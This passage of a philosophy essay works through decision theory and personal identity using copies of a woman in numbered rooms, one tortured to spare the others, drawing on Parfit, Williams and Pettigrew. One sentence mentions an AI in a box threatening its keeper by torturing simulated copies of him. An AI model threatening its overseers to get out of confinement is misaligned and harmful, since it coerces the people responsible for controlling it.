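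In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, Theodora, who wakes twice with no memory of the first waking and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Theodora's behaviour depends on Dorothea's through a particular curve, which lets Dorothea treat her twin as someone who simulates her three times at each waking and usually copies the majority. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real. Three policies are then acceptable. Cooperating about 88% of the time is the best, with an expected utility of about 2.19. Never cooperating is worth about 2.08. Cooperating about 36% of the time is worth only 1.68, the lowest of any policy she could have.

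The same thing happens in Bomb if the simulated woman also sees a bomb and wants the real one to survive. (This calculation applies the paper's method but is not a result from the paper.) If she expects to take Right, the real woman sees a bomb too, so she is equally likely to be real or simulated. Switching to Left would save 100 dollars if she is simulated and kill her if she is real, so she stays with Right. If she expects to take Left, the real woman almost never sees a bomb, so anyone who sees one is almost certainly simulated. Switching to Right would make the predictor put a bomb in the box that the real woman is going to take, so she stays with Left. Both policies are acceptable, and CDT doesn't determine which to expect.

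The method can fail when a tiny change in the agent's policy can make someone else's behaviour jump, because F is then discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, no reasonable set of beliefs makes the best policy acceptable under CDT. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of herself who might exist and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

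Cooper and colleagues' approach can also handle agents who observe different things. They mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear shoes of different colours. If each twin is certain which twin she is from the colour of her shoes, CDT again leads both to defect. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent to give some probability to being someone who sees something different. They also extend their main result to policies that give a separate instruction for each observation.

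That doesn't seem to help in room 1. The method assigns utility to how the whole situation ends, so every version of the agent wants the same result. The simulated player in Newcomb's problem receives no money, and takes one box only because she wants the real player to be rich. If the ten copies share a concern for their total loss, CDT already tells the copy in room 1 to accept. If she cares only about her own loss, she would need some reason to think she might be in another room, despite the number on her door. The twins in odd shoes have such a reason only because each twin's choice depends on the other's, whereas the women in rooms 2 to 10 don't choose anything.

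## The objection from changed preferences

Torture may change what a person wants. The copy in room 1 might accept it because she cares about the other nine, but an hour later she might care only about making it stop. She would then have different values from the woman who chose the policy, and it isn't obvious why she should carry out a plan that no longer serves anything she wants.

Torture could change a person's values, but short-sightedness doesn't require such a change. A reader of *Where do selfish values come from?* compared selfishness to a number that marks a position in a computer's files. On another computer, the same number points to different data. Similarly, the copy in room 1 can refuse because she has learned whom "me" refers to, even though her values haven't changed.

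Some arithmetic helps to distinguish learning something new from a change in preferences. (It extends the invented case, as do the other sums on the rooms below.) Suppose that the copy in room 1 can quit halfway through, when she has lost 25 and would lose another 25 by continuing. If she quits, all ten copies lose 10 each, as if she had refused. If w is the weight she gives to another copy's loss, she should continue if 25 is less than 10 + 90w, so w must be above 1/6. At the start, it had to be above 4/9. So if she cared enough to accept, she cares more than enough to continue, because she has only half the pain left to suffer. If she quits anyway, perhaps she has learned that the remaining pain is worse than she expected. Otherwise, she now cares less about the others, compared with herself, than she did when she accepted.

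### What a change of values would affect

A copy whose values have changed may stop cooperating, and then she has suffered for nothing. Her choices may also stop matching those of the other copies, which matters when the copies rely on acting alike. Even if she can't quit and nobody relies on her choices, she may complain that what she wants now should count for something.

Torture quickly makes a copy different from the original. In an online discussion of copying, one participant thought it was acceptable to have a copy of oneself tortured because this would hurt nobody else. Another replied that the copy would soon be a different person, and probably very angry about the decision.

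Even under UDT 1.1, a copy with a new utility function may choose a different policy from the others. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, cooperation was the better choice only if the players' choices matched more than 50.05% of the time, and torturing one player beforehand could easily lower the match rate below that. Choices that the copies made before the torture still match. For example, when the AI in the box threatens its keeper, the simulated keepers answer before they are tortured, so the torture can't affect the link between their answers. Two deterministic copies who undergo exactly the same torture would also still make the same choices, and would break at the same moment.

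*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time and sketches some positive results for versions of UDT. Those results hold only under certain conditions, which a torturer has no reason to maintain.

Only one copy acts in the numbered rooms, so her choices don't need to match anyone else's, but it matters a great deal whether she quits.

### Whether the copy holds out

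Suppose that the copy in room 1 holds out to the end with probability h and otherwise quits halfway. If she holds out, the total loss is 50. If she quits, it is 125, which is the 25 she has already lost plus 10 for each of the ten copies. The expected total from accepting is

50h + 125(1 − h) = 125 − 75h

Refusing costs 100, so accepting is better only if h is above 1/3.

It also matters when she quits. If she breaks after a fraction f of the torture, accepting is better when

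h > fT / (NL − (1 − f)T)

where N is the number of copies, T the harm of the torture and L each copy's loss if she refuses. If she breaks after a tenth of the torture, a 9% chance of holding out is enough. If she breaks after nine tenths, she needs a 47% chance, because failing so late wastes nearly all the suffering. With 100 copies and a break halfway, the threshold falls to about 2.6%. A large group could therefore favour starting the torture of a copy who will almost certainly give up.

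A partly selfish copy also has more reason to refuse at the start if she doubts that she will hold out. If her chance of holding out, h, is 1/2, she should accept only if w is above 0.72, compared with 0.44 if she is sure to hold out. At h = 1/3, she would have to care about the others as much as about herself just to be indifferent between accepting and refusing.

### Binding the copy or asking her again

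The woman could avoid the risk of quitting by binding the copy in advance, for instance with a door that stays locked until the torture is over. The alternative is a policy of continuing consent, under which the copy can stop at any time. The expected total losses are:

| Chance that she would hold out | Accept, free to quit | Accept, bound | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 65 | 50 | 100 |
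| 0.5 | 87.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 50 | 100 |
| 0 | 125 | 50 | 100 |

By these totals, binding is never worse and usually much better. But the totals include only the copies' losses and leave out any further wrong in holding someone who begs to be let out. If overriding her plea adds a loss of x, the total loss from binding is 50 + (1 − h)x. Whatever h is, binding beats leaving her free to quit only if x is below 75, the difference in loss between a torture she abandons and one she completes. Binding beats refusing only if x is below 50/(1 − h).

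If x is 80, for example, binding is no longer the best policy unless she is certain to hold out. The copies should leave her free to quit if h is above 1/3, and refuse from the start if h is lower. Someone who thinks no benefit to the others could justify overriding the plea would make the same choices.

Who locks the door may matter too. If the copy in room 1 reads her number, agrees and locks herself in, she is committing herself an hour ahead. But if the woman arranged the lock the night before, the copy may never have agreed.

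### The husband who loses his ideals

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later, and to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. By middle age he has become cynical, and he asks her to revoke the document and tells her he releases her from the promise.

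Ordinarily, a person who receives a promise can cancel it. Parfit allows an exception when something clouds the person's judgement. Someone who has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes can't cancel the promise by begging for one, and Parfit suggests that extreme stress or pain might have the same effect as addiction. Nothing clouds the husband's judgement, but his wife may still feel bound. Parfit explains that she made her promise to the young man, and may regard her husband as only a "later self" of that man.

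This way of talking fits what Parfit calls the Complex View of personal identity. On this view, a person's survival over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. Parfit compares it to the survival of a nation. When the connections become weak enough, describing one life as a series of selves can be more accurate, much as historians divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union.

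Suppose a guard has promised the woman not to unlock room 1, and the copy inside begs him to open it. She is in extreme pain, so Parfit's exception seems to apply, and the guard needn't treat her plea as releasing him from the promise. He could check by pausing the torture, letting her recover and asking again. If she calmly says that she no longer cares about the other copies and wants to leave, he can't attribute her request to the pain. Like the wife, he would have to say that he made his promise to someone else.

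But if the copy has become someone else, it is harder to see how the woman could commit her to being tortured. Parfit notes that a person can clearly promise to help someone's later selves. But when she promises that she and all her later selves will do something, one can plausibly reply that she can bind only her present self. So the more the torture changes the copy, the less able the copy is to release the guard, but the weaker the woman's authority over the copy also becomes. The husband gave away only land, whereas binding a copy who has become a different self is more like the version of the case in which the copy in room 2 holds the button and the copy in room 1 suffers.

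Parfit says that the Complex View makes such claims more plausible but doesn't imply any of them. A later self might inherit an earlier self's commitments, just as some people think children inherit their parents'.

### Fear of pain after a change of mind

*The Self and the Future* (Williams 1970) gives strong reasons to doubt that the same idea should comfort someone facing torture. Even if the person in agony will have a different character, she may still have reason to fear that agony as her own. The paper starts, however, with a story that seems to support the opposite view.

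A machine will give each of two people, A and B, the other's memories and character. Afterwards, one body will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Before the exchange, each person must choose, for selfish reasons, which body gets which treatment. Suppose A asks for B's body to get the money, and it does. The person in that body then remembers making the choice and is delighted with it. A seems to have moved to B's body and chosen wisely.

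Williams then tells the story differently. Someone has a man in his power and says that he will torture him tomorrow. He adds that the man will first forget this warning, then that he will lose all his memories, and finally that he will have false memories that fit another person's life. None of this would cheer the man up. Yet he faces exactly what happens to A's body in the first story. Williams breaks the change into six cases:

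1. A loses his memory.
2. His character changes as well.
3. He gets a new character and invented memories.
4. The new character and memories resemble B's.
5. The machine copies them from B, who stays as he was.
6. The machine also gives B the character and memories that A had.

After each change, A's body is tortured. A clearly has reason to fear the pain in the first case, and it is hard to find a later step that removes that reason. The last step changes only what happens to B.

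Some fears depend on what a person will be like. Someone who is terrified of heights has less reason to dread standing on a mountain if he will have lost the phobia by then. Williams thinks physical pain is different because it is "absolutely minimally dependent on character or belief". If he is right, neither the woman nor the copy in room 1 can count the loss as less than 50 on the grounds that the sufferer's values will have changed. That doesn't necessarily give them a reason to do what the changed copy asks.

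Williams finds both versions of his story convincing and doesn't know which choice would be wise. He points out that the first describes A from the outside, while the second asks what someone can expect for himself. Ninan writes in *Williams on the Self and the Future* (2021) that much of the later discussion concerns how to interpret that difference.

Williams says that the result would be even harder to describe if the experimenter had produced two people with A's character and memories. The woman falling asleep is in roughly that position. She might feel like someone who knows that one of five people will be hurt, and who fears it will be her but hopes it won't. But this mix of fear and hope makes sense only if the person hurt will turn out either to be her or not. Soares allowed that which copy is "you" might be a matter of definition. Williams thinks that such an answer is useless to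 a person awaiting torture, because she can't half-expect pain based on how people choose to use a word.

### Weighing the values of changing selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a way to take changing values into account. He had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because becoming a parent might change what he valued. His solution is to treat a person as something like a company made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The executive uses her own beliefs about what will happen, but values each outcome s by a weighted average:

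U(s) = Σ αᵢ × Uᵢ(s)

Here Uᵢ(s) is how good outcome s is by the values self i would have in that outcome, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A self can get more weight if the present self has benefited from its sacrifices, shares more memories and beliefs with it, or has similar values.

The account can be stretched to the numbered rooms, although Pettigrew wrote it for the successive selves of one person. Suppose that the woman values the outcomes by the total loss, at −50 for accepting and −100 for refusing, and that nine of her copies keep her values. Torture would change the tenth, who would then value the outcome at −300. If the copy in room 1 refuses, nobody's values change and all the selves agree on −100. With α as the weight of the tortured copy, accepting is better if

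−50(1 − α) − 300α > −100

which means that α must be below 0.2. If the woman and her ten copies all have equal weight, α is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the copy should accept. She would have to value the outcome below −600 to reverse the result.

So on Pettigrew's account the tortured copy's new preferences count, but they don't give her a veto. Continuing consent does give her one.

Pettigrew's account also gives a self less weight the further its values lie from the present ones, which looks less attractive here than in Pettigrew's own example. In that example, Fernando can bind himself now to give 10% of his future pension to charity, although he knows that after retiring he will want his children to have the money. If his later self had a fixed weight, a strong enough wish to keep the money would outweigh everything else. Under Pettigrew's rule, the later self gets less weight because its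 values differ, so Fernando binds himself.

For the tortured copy, this could mean that the more she comes to hate the policy, the less her view counts. Suppose she values the outcome at −1,300. The woman would refuse if the copy's view had a weight of 0.09, but accept if that weight fell to 0.03 as the copy's values moved away from her own. Lowering the weight is easier to defend if the woman has already counted the pain itself in full, as Williams's argument suggests she should, and the lower weight applies only to the copy's new opinions about whether the torture is worthwhile.

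Torture might also change a copy's preferences in the opposite direction, leaving her glad to suffer for the others. In a later paper on "nudges", which steer people's choices, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's worry that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Such approval seems a poor justification, and a torturer who produced it with a drug would hardly have obtained consent. A defender of the policy could then ask why protests that the torture produces should count against it. One answer is that a person needs no special authority to object to her own agony, but anyone who wants to inflict it needs her permission.

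Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that outside forces can change a person's values, and that philosophers have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy. Torture is an especially clear example of such a force.

### Whether later selves are other people

Another online argument was about whether a person should treat her future selves as separate agents. One participant said that a present and a future self can want different things without being irrational, just as two people can. Another replied that making a decision takes time, so a self that existed only for an instant couldn't decide anything. He gave the example of someone who is much more impatient about immediate rewards than distant ones. Today she agrees to pay 55 dollars on Friday for 100 dollars on Saturday. On Friday, she agrees to pay 105 dollars on Saturday for 50 dollars immediately. Together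 the trades lose her 10 dollars, which she could have foreseen.

The first participant thought this was no worse than two people losing out in a prisoner's dilemma. Pettigrew also denies that being open to such losses makes someone irrational. He points out that anyone whose preferences change can lose money this way. For example, someone might pay to swap a theatre ticket in the morning and pay again to swap it back in the afternoon.

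The participant who defended a single self over time also argued that time differs from space, because a person needs future selves to be an agent but would still be one if everybody else disappeared. If that is right, the copy in room 1 has a special connection to the woman who will be in agony in that room an hour later, but not to the copy in room 7. That connection gives her a reason to refuse. If her later self is simply another agent, she can weigh that woman's 50 against the 100 that all ten would otherwise lose, as she would for strangers, but she then needs to justify imposing the torture on someone else.

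Dai's two-part utility function, in which only the agent's concern for herself changes with observation, offers a middle course. Applied to torture, it would let the copy's self-concern grow without destroying her reason to continue. Let s be how much she now cares about her own losses, compared with the start. Halfway through, she continues if 25s is less than 10s + 90w, or

s < 6w

If w is ½, she holds out as long as her concern for herself hasn't more than tripled.

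Dai was thinking about how values should respond to information, and raised the idea as a possibility rather than a worked-out theory. Severe pain may well also damage a person's concern for others. If w falls to zero, the copy quits even if her self-concern has barely grown.

### Planning for the change

A defender of the policy can reply that a good policy takes predictable changes into account, so it can include the instruction "If you have been in pain for an hour, continue." But that instruction works only if the copy still follows the policy after an hour of pain. Resolute choice has the same weakness, because torture may destroy the woman's resolve. She does better as a sophisticated chooser, who would estimate h and then decide whether to accept, refuse or lock the door.

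This is a good answer to the worry that the copy will quit, provided that the woman can estimate h. If she has never experienced torture, she and her copies, who share her memories, have little evidence about h. Suppose that h could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The harm from accepting is then 110 at the low end and 80 at the high end, compared with 100 from refusing. If she is sure that h is either 0.2 or 0.6 and thinks the two are equally likely, she can use the average of 0.4, which gives 95, and accept. If she has no idea how likely the different values are, the calculation gives no answer. She could learn more by torturing a copy as a test, but that would defeat the purpose.

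She may also predict the wrong kind of change. A copy who breaks might take revenge on the others as well as quitting. If the others lose an additional 50 in total as a result, accepting is better only when h is above 0.6, so a woman who expected nothing worse than quitting would have accepted far too readily.

Even a perfect forecast doesn't settle whether the copy's new wishes should count. Parfit's young Russian foresaw what he might later ask for, so he made his wife promise to refuse. If h is zero, the woman who installs the lock can be certain that a copy of her will beg to be let out and that nobody will open the door, but knowing this doesn't give her the copy's permission.
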